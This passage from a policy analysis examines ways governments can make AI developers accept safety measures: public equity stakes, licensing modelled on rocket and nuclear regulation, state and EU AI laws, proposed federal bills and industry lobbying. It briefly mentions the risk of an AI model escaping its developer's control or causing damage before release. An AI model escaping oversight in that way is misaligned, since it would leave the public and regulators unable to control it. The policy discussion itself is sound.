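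The commissioners would be more independent than Anthropic's trustees in some respects. They would come from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and at most four of the seven could be from one party. One would represent public safety or national security. They could not have worked for an AI company in the two years before serving, or take a job or pay from one for five years after. Cuéllar moved from Anthropic's trust to its management without any such wait. The commission would pay its costs out of the fund, so legislators who disliked its safety decisions could not simply cut its annual budget, but they would also lose a yearly occasion to question the commissioners.

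Opponents object to more than the safety terms. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that putting the government in the boardroom would slow innovation and deprive people of new products. Sanders would accept some slowing, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Others object that the government would seize private property. Gioino notes that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned, while Sanders would take shares from private investors. The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* predicts constitutional challenges.

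The bill could also reduce the money available to AI developers. It would bar companies with other businesses from owning an AI company, so Amazon and Google would apparently have to give up their 28% of Anthropic. Investors might pay less for new shares too, because the company would have to issue one share to the public for each one it sold.

### The regulator as shareholder

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned against any arrangement that would make the government less willing to impose safety rules that might reduce the value of its shares. The record of publicly owned utilities gives some support to this worry. They broke environmental rules more often than similar private utilities, and regulators were less likely to fine them for air pollution.

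The objection needs more explanation than it usually gets, because accidents also cost the public money. Suppose again that a company could earn an extra $2 billion by skipping six weeks of tests, with a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of harm to other people. A government with 5% of the company would gain $100 million from skipping the tests, and one with 50% would gain $1 billion. If most of the victims were its citizens, they would face close to $5 billion in expected harm. A government that counted both the gain and the harm would insist on the tests even if it owned half the company.

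However, officials may consider only the dividend, because voters would notice a smaller payment but nobody can point to an accident that a test prevented. Such payments can vary widely from year to year. For example, Alaska paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's office estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American just over $1,000 a year. A safety delay that cut the value of the companies by 2% would reduce that payment by about $20. With stakes of 5% instead of 50%, the payment would be about $100 and the loss about $2. Larger stakes therefore give the public more votes but also give politicians more reason to protect the share price.

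The federal government already has a financial interest in these companies because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, yet few people conclude that it cannot regulate profitable companies. By this reasoning, a 5% non-voting stake is much like a small extra tax, and some critics of the proposals would prefer a tax. But a tax covers thousands of companies, while an AI fund's returns would depend on a few. An official who delayed one of those companies' models would directly reduce the fund's value.

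Supporters of public ownership have suggested ways to limit the conflict:

- **A separate fund.** Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government doesn't regulate the companies at home as their shareholder through that fund. An American AI fund would own the very companies that Washington regulates. Sanders would let the president dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but courts have narrowed protections of this kind in recent years.
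- **Passive shares.** These stop politicians from running a company, as the Intel deal tries to do. They leave the government with the same financial interest, though, and give up the votes that it could use for safety. A golden share without dividends works the other way round and avoids Purser's problem, at the risk of political misuse.
- **An independent regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the federal government owns, and has fined it. An AI regulator with its own powers and no part in managing the shares could do the same.

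The independent regulator is the best of these answers, but the Intel deal sets an awkward precedent. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also contains NIST, whose centre tests AI models. If the same department held shares in OpenAI, one secretary would oversee both the investment and the testers. Congress could avoid this by putting the shares and the testing in separate agencies.

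The government can also force a safety measure without owning anything. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and news of the proposed 5% stake came six days later. An investor in OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a political move to win favour with the administration. Altman had been suggesting the idea for more than a year, so the delay cannot fully explain the proposal. But Congress should be wary of accepting $42.6 billion in shares from a company while officials are deciding when it may release its models.

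### Open global investment

A national fund would leave out everyone abroad who might be harmed by an American AI system. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes instead that private companies develop artificial general intelligence and that people, funds and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them. The companies would have stronger governance than usual, and the host government would set rules for responsible development. Other countries would need some assurance that the host would not seize their shares.

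Bostrom's case is largely practical. Stock exchanges, company law and AI companies already exist, so governments would not have to design an international laboratory from scratch if AGI arrived soon. A foreign government that owned part of a successful American developer would also share in its profits, so it would have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

He also argues that the company and its host government would each hold a veto. The government could use its laws to stop a dangerous project, and the company could refuse to build something the government wanted. If the government ran the project itself, its officials would have both powers. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use shows why a company's veto might matter to people outside government.

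The same dispute shows how uneven the two vetoes could be. Anthropic had enough other customers to withstand the Pentagon's sanctions, but the government would probably press much harder over a system it considered decisive for national security. A foreign shareholder would have no veto then, and might not be able to stop the host government from taking over the company.

Open investment also spreads profits more easily than control. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't elect a director against the founders' wishes, and having shareholders from more countries wouldn't change that. For safety, Bostrom's model therefore relies heavily on the host government's rules and on how independent the company's directors are. People with no savings would receive no profits unless their government bought shares for them. Richer countries would start with an advantage, and some already have a stake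 in AI developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, co-led OpenAI's March 2026 funding round.

### Votes that follow investment: Intelsat

Governments once shared ownership of a new technology on commercial lines. In 1964 the United States and other countries, mostly Western, set up Intelsat to run communications satellites. Each member's share of the investment determined its votes. Comsat, a private company created by the US Congress, represented the United States and began with about 61% of the votes.

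Comsat could not take important decisions alone. It needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percentage points of the vote, about a third of the 39 points they held between them. Those members had too few votes to pass anything without Comsat, so the American side had a veto, but enough of them together could also block a decision. Two partners with different interests had to agree, much as in Bostrom's model, except that here foreign governments had a formal part in the decision.

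European members complained that the Americans still had too much power, especially because Comsat both managed the satellites and held most of the votes. The permanent agreement, which came into force in 1973, tied each member's investment to how much it used the system and capped any one member at 40% of the votes on the governing board. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

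Tying votes to use made sense for satellites, since the members that relied on them most had the strongest reason to keep them working. It would be a poor rule for deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model, because the heaviest users would gain most from an early release, while an accident could hurt people in countries with few votes or none. Forethought's proposal for an international AI project avoids part of this problem by counting founding members as well as votes.

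Intelsat also depended on its members not competing with it. They had to consult the organisation before setting up separate international satellite systems that might harm it. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private American competitors were in the national interest, and the first was operating by the end of the decade. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A shared AI project could delay a dangerous model only if its members also stopped their own companies from releasing similar ones.

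## Laws that bind a developer whoever pays

A government can stop a developer that it neither pays nor owns. One way is to make an activity illegal without a licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a rocket whether the customer is NASA, a satellite company or the rocket's own builder. Nuclear regulators can close a highly profitable reactor. No American law requires a licence to release an AI model, but in June 2026 federal officials held back OpenAI's newest model and used export controls to cut off access to two of Anthropic's.

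### What a regulator can take away

The leverage formula works for a regulator if F is the income that the regulator can block and R is what the developer could still earn without permission, for example from its older models or in other countries.

Suppose a regulator asks the hypothetical laboratory to run the same $300 million programme of tests. The laboratory's new model would bring in $1 billion a month, while customers who stayed with the older models would pay $400 million a month. Keeping the new model off the market for six months would therefore lose the laboratory $3.6 billion. Everyone can see a release, so d is close to 1. Even if the laboratory saw only a 10% chance that the regulator would block the model, it would run the tests, because its expected loss of $360 million would exceed what the tests cost. The small funder in the earlier table could not obtain those tests.

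The regulator needs little money to enforce these laws, because its inspectors and lawyers cost almost nothing compared with the data centres it inspects. A licensing requirement also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the activity is illegal until the regulator approves it.

Fines are weaker unless they are very large. If the only penalty for skipping the tests is $1 million, a laboratory that cares only about money will skip them, even if it is certain to be fined.

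### Licences for rockets

Congress gave the Department of Transportation the power to license private launches in 1984, and the FAA took over the licensing in 1995. The agency mainly considers danger to people on the ground and in other aircraft. A company must show, among other things, that it expects no more than one public casualty per 10,000 launches. The rule also applies to SpaceX's flights for NASA, although NASA separately certifies the capsules that carry its astronauts.

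The FAA used this power after SpaceX first launched its full Starship rocket on 20 April 2023. The engines tore up the concrete under the launch pad and scattered debris. The rocket then tumbled out of control, and its self-destruct system took too long to break it up. The FAA would not allow another flight until SpaceX had investigated. In September it accepted SpaceX's report, which listed 63 corrections, and on 15 November it issued a new licence. Starship flew again three days later, almost seven months after the first attempt.

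In September 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for breaking the terms of its licences on two launches in 2023. Elon Musk threatened to sue, but SpaceX could easily have afforded the fine. Going seven months without a test flight mattered far more, because the company wanted to move quickly. In October 2023 one of its vice-presidents, William Gerstenmaier, had asked senators to give the FAA's launch office more staff because slow licensing was holding SpaceX back. An understaffed regulator can delay a developer without improving safety.

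The people on board have much less protection. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA for eight years from regulating spacecraft to protect the crew and passengers, unless a design or practice had already killed or seriously injured someone or had come close to doing so. Companies must tell passengers in writing about the risks and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must sign a consent form. Supporters of the ban argued that the industry was too young for anyone to know which rules would work.

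Congress has extended the ban every time it was about to expire. In 2012 it moved the end date to October 2015, and in November 2015, after a short extension, to October 2023. After several more short extensions, in May 2024 Congress set the date at 1 January 2028. The 2015 law came a year after Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart on a test flight, killing the co-pilot.

Treating spaceflight passengers and bystanders differently is reasonable, since passengers choose the risk. On the same principle, AI users could accept some risks to themselves, but the law would have to protect everyone else from the model. Congress has extended a temporary ban on rules in spaceflight to more than 20 years, which is more worrying for AI because technology companies have asked Congress to override state AI laws for a fixed period.

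### Nuclear licences and the Price-Anderson Act

Private nuclear plants have needed a federal licence since the 1950s. For decades a company had to get a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. The licence decision came after the company had spent most of the money, so a refusal could ruin it. The threat of refusal was therefore very powerful but hard for officials to carry out. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a combined licence that settles most questions before construction begins.

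The commission can also close a working plant. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom reactors in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant stayed shut for two years. The commission also proposed fining the owner $1.25 million, the largest fine it had proposed up to then, but two years without generating electricity cost the company much more.

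In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies were unwilling to build plants if an accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act, which required each operator to buy the $60 million of insurance, committed the government to pay up to another $500 million, and capped total liability to victims at $560 million. The Supreme Court upheld this limit in 1978.

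In 1975 Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act to begin moving the cost of nuclear accidents from taxpayers to the industry. Each operator still buys its own insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. The two layers total roughly $16 billion. If that ran out, Congress would decide whether to provide more. In 2024 it extended the act to the end of 2065.

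The shared payments give each company a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up their own body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer has required membership. The leading AI developers are few enough to do the same, but they would have to let competitors' inspectors into their laboratories.

A limit on liability gives a company less reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion would run the tests, because skipping them would gain it $2 billion but cost it an expected $5 billion in damages. If the law limited its liability to $16 billion, the 1% chance of an accident would cost it only $160 million, and it would skip the tests. The nuclear arrangement makes sense only because the same companies also need a licence.

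Congress might one day offer AI developers a similar bargain, but it has less need to. Utilities would not build reactors without protection, whereas the biggest technology companies are already building data centres without it, so Congress would be giving up victims' claims to encourage construction that is already under way.

### State and European AI laws

California first tried something close to a licence with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers test their models and put safeguards in place, with outside audits, before release. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's study of the bill that followed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe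 before acting.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mostly requires developers to publish information. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state and not punish employees who raise concerns about such risks.

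SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, though only the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty. The company writes the promises and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its commitment to pause, as it did in February 2026, without breaking SB 53. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI said it was complying with the law.

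The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker text, closer to California's, before signing it in December.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Largest penalty | Can officials block a model? |
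|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Test models; assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents; protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

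The European Union's law is the strongest of the three. The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and restrict or recall a model from the European market. Its fines could also be large enough to change a developer's decisions. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. On the leverage test, a developer facing a fine of that size would spend $300 million on tests if it saw more than a 30% chance of having to pay the fine. Under the California law, it would spend that much only if it faced hundreds of fines.

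The commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, which is little time to build a case against a large company. A developer can also reduce its exposure by keeping a model out of Europe, as Meta did with one model in 2024, citing unpredictable rules. Europeans would then be safer from direct misuse of the model, but an accident elsewhere could still reach them.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus across these laws on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. Such frameworks help outsiders notice problems, which raises d in the leverage formula. In the two American states, though, a developer that ignores a problem they find risks little beyond its reputation.

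### Approval without a law

The Trump administration spent months playing down the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in its position to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump then signed an executive order that asks leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. Submission is voluntary (The Statesman, *Why the US government could soon own stock*).

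OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 soon suggested that the word might mean little. The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company said it was delaying the full launch at the government's request. Only a small group of vetted partners would get access, and OpenAI had shared their details with the authorities. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval.

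OpenAI had good reason to take the warning seriously. The first American export controls applied to an AI model had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable worldwide for most of June, until access returned on 1 July. At the revenue rate reported in May, Anthropic was taking in about $3.9 billion a month. The two models brought in only part of that, and some customers could switch to older ones, but even a tenth of the company's monthly revenue would be more than the whole Pentagon contract. The government got more from OpenAI with a warning than the Pentagon had got from Anthropic by threatening to cancel a contract.

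This gave officials leverage over safety, and their concern was serious, since a model that is very good at hacking could help criminals attack hospitals or banks. But the arrangement lacked much of what makes licensing fair. A company that applies for a launch licence can read the FAA's rules beforehand, knows how long the agency has to decide, and can appeal. OpenAI had to satisfy officials who were acting under an order that called the process voluntary. Earlier in the year, during the Pentagon dispute, the same administration had tried to make Anthropic remove restrictions. An official with unwritten power to approve models could use it to make them safer or to force companies to remove restrictions.

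The administration has since made the arrangement somewhat more formal. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. On 3 December they agreed that each company would set up an internal safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set January dates for standards on controlling models and for reviews by company boards.

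The accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). The companies will also choose their own auditors. But after June they may suspect that the government would find other ways to punish a company that ignored the accord.

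### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would give the government a legal power to block a model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
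| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards |
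| Who could block a model | Commerce Department, if it finds the model dangerous | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to how the FAA licenses rockets. Its approval requirement would write into law roughly what the administration did with GPT-5.6.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act first. In the version introduced in July, which Trahan has since revised, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with fresh findings. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order,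 and could then go to court.

These protections would make political misuse harder. They would also require the government to prove that a model was dangerous, which testers often cannot do even when they have good reason to worry. The secretary would depend on warnings from the independent organisations, which the developers would hire. The July version tried to limit this conflict of interest by making the government license the organisations and requiring the Government Accountability Office to report on their independence every year.

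The July penalties for defying an emergency order reached $10 million a day. Anthropic was earning roughly $129 million a day at its reported May rate, so a large developer could have afforded the fine. The threat of criminal charges for wilful violations would probably have worried its executives more.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release. The earlier test matters because a dangerous model could escape or cause damage before any customer saw it. The regulator could also require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders, whereas Price-Anderson limited the liability of reactor operators.

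Its sponsors have published an outline and a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her as saying, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill on the first day of its next session in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Like Sanders's bill, all three will lapse if they have not passed before that session begins, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump could veto a bill he disliked.

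### Can AI money write the rules?

Licences and fines bind developers whoever funds them, but developers and their investors can spend money to influence lawmakers and elections. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a group of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026.

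The spending is small compared with what a rule could cost. A six-week pause that idled all of Anthropic's research computers would waste about $6.5 billion. Spending $125 million to prevent such a rule would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the rule by two percentage points. Hashim and colleagues cite an analysis in which Irwin expects AI money in the 2028 elections to far exceed the sums spent in 2026.

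Companies can also draft the law themselves. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing legislators a federal bill it had drafted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and the bill would override some state laws.

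Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act of the time and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. The criticism is fair, since officials held back models in June without having to meet a threshold like the draft's. But after the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic also had a reason unrelated to profit for wanting clear limits, since officials could punish it again if they had a vague power to block models.

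The companies do not all want the same thing, which makes it harder for them to control the outcome. Anthropic supported SB 53, which other technology companies and trade groups opposed. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and therefore often opposes Leading the Future.

The industry has also lost important fights. European legislators passed the AI Act despite heavy lobbying. Its rules for the most capable models took effect on schedule in August 2025, although dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that technology companies lost on the same issue in the Senate and in Connecticut.

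The federal bills became less favorable to the companies during 2026. In June a bipartisan House draft proposed to override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state rules like those in California, New York and Illinois. In September consumer, safety and family groups asked the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to let the government set binding standards and to keep strong state laws. By December none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws.

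Companies have had more success using money to weaken laws than to prevent them, and governors have been more receptive than legislators. The California and New York legislatures both voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governors Newsom and Hochul removed the bans after technology companies campaigned against the bills. Lobbying may not explain their decisions, since both gave other reasons and governors have to consider jobs and tax revenue. But a company that wants to stop a bill only has to persuade the governor, rather than half the legislature.

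The White House can also pressure states. A Republican legislator in Utah, Doug Fiefia, sponsored a bill on advanced AI that died in the state senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter calling it unfixable. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will join the senate.
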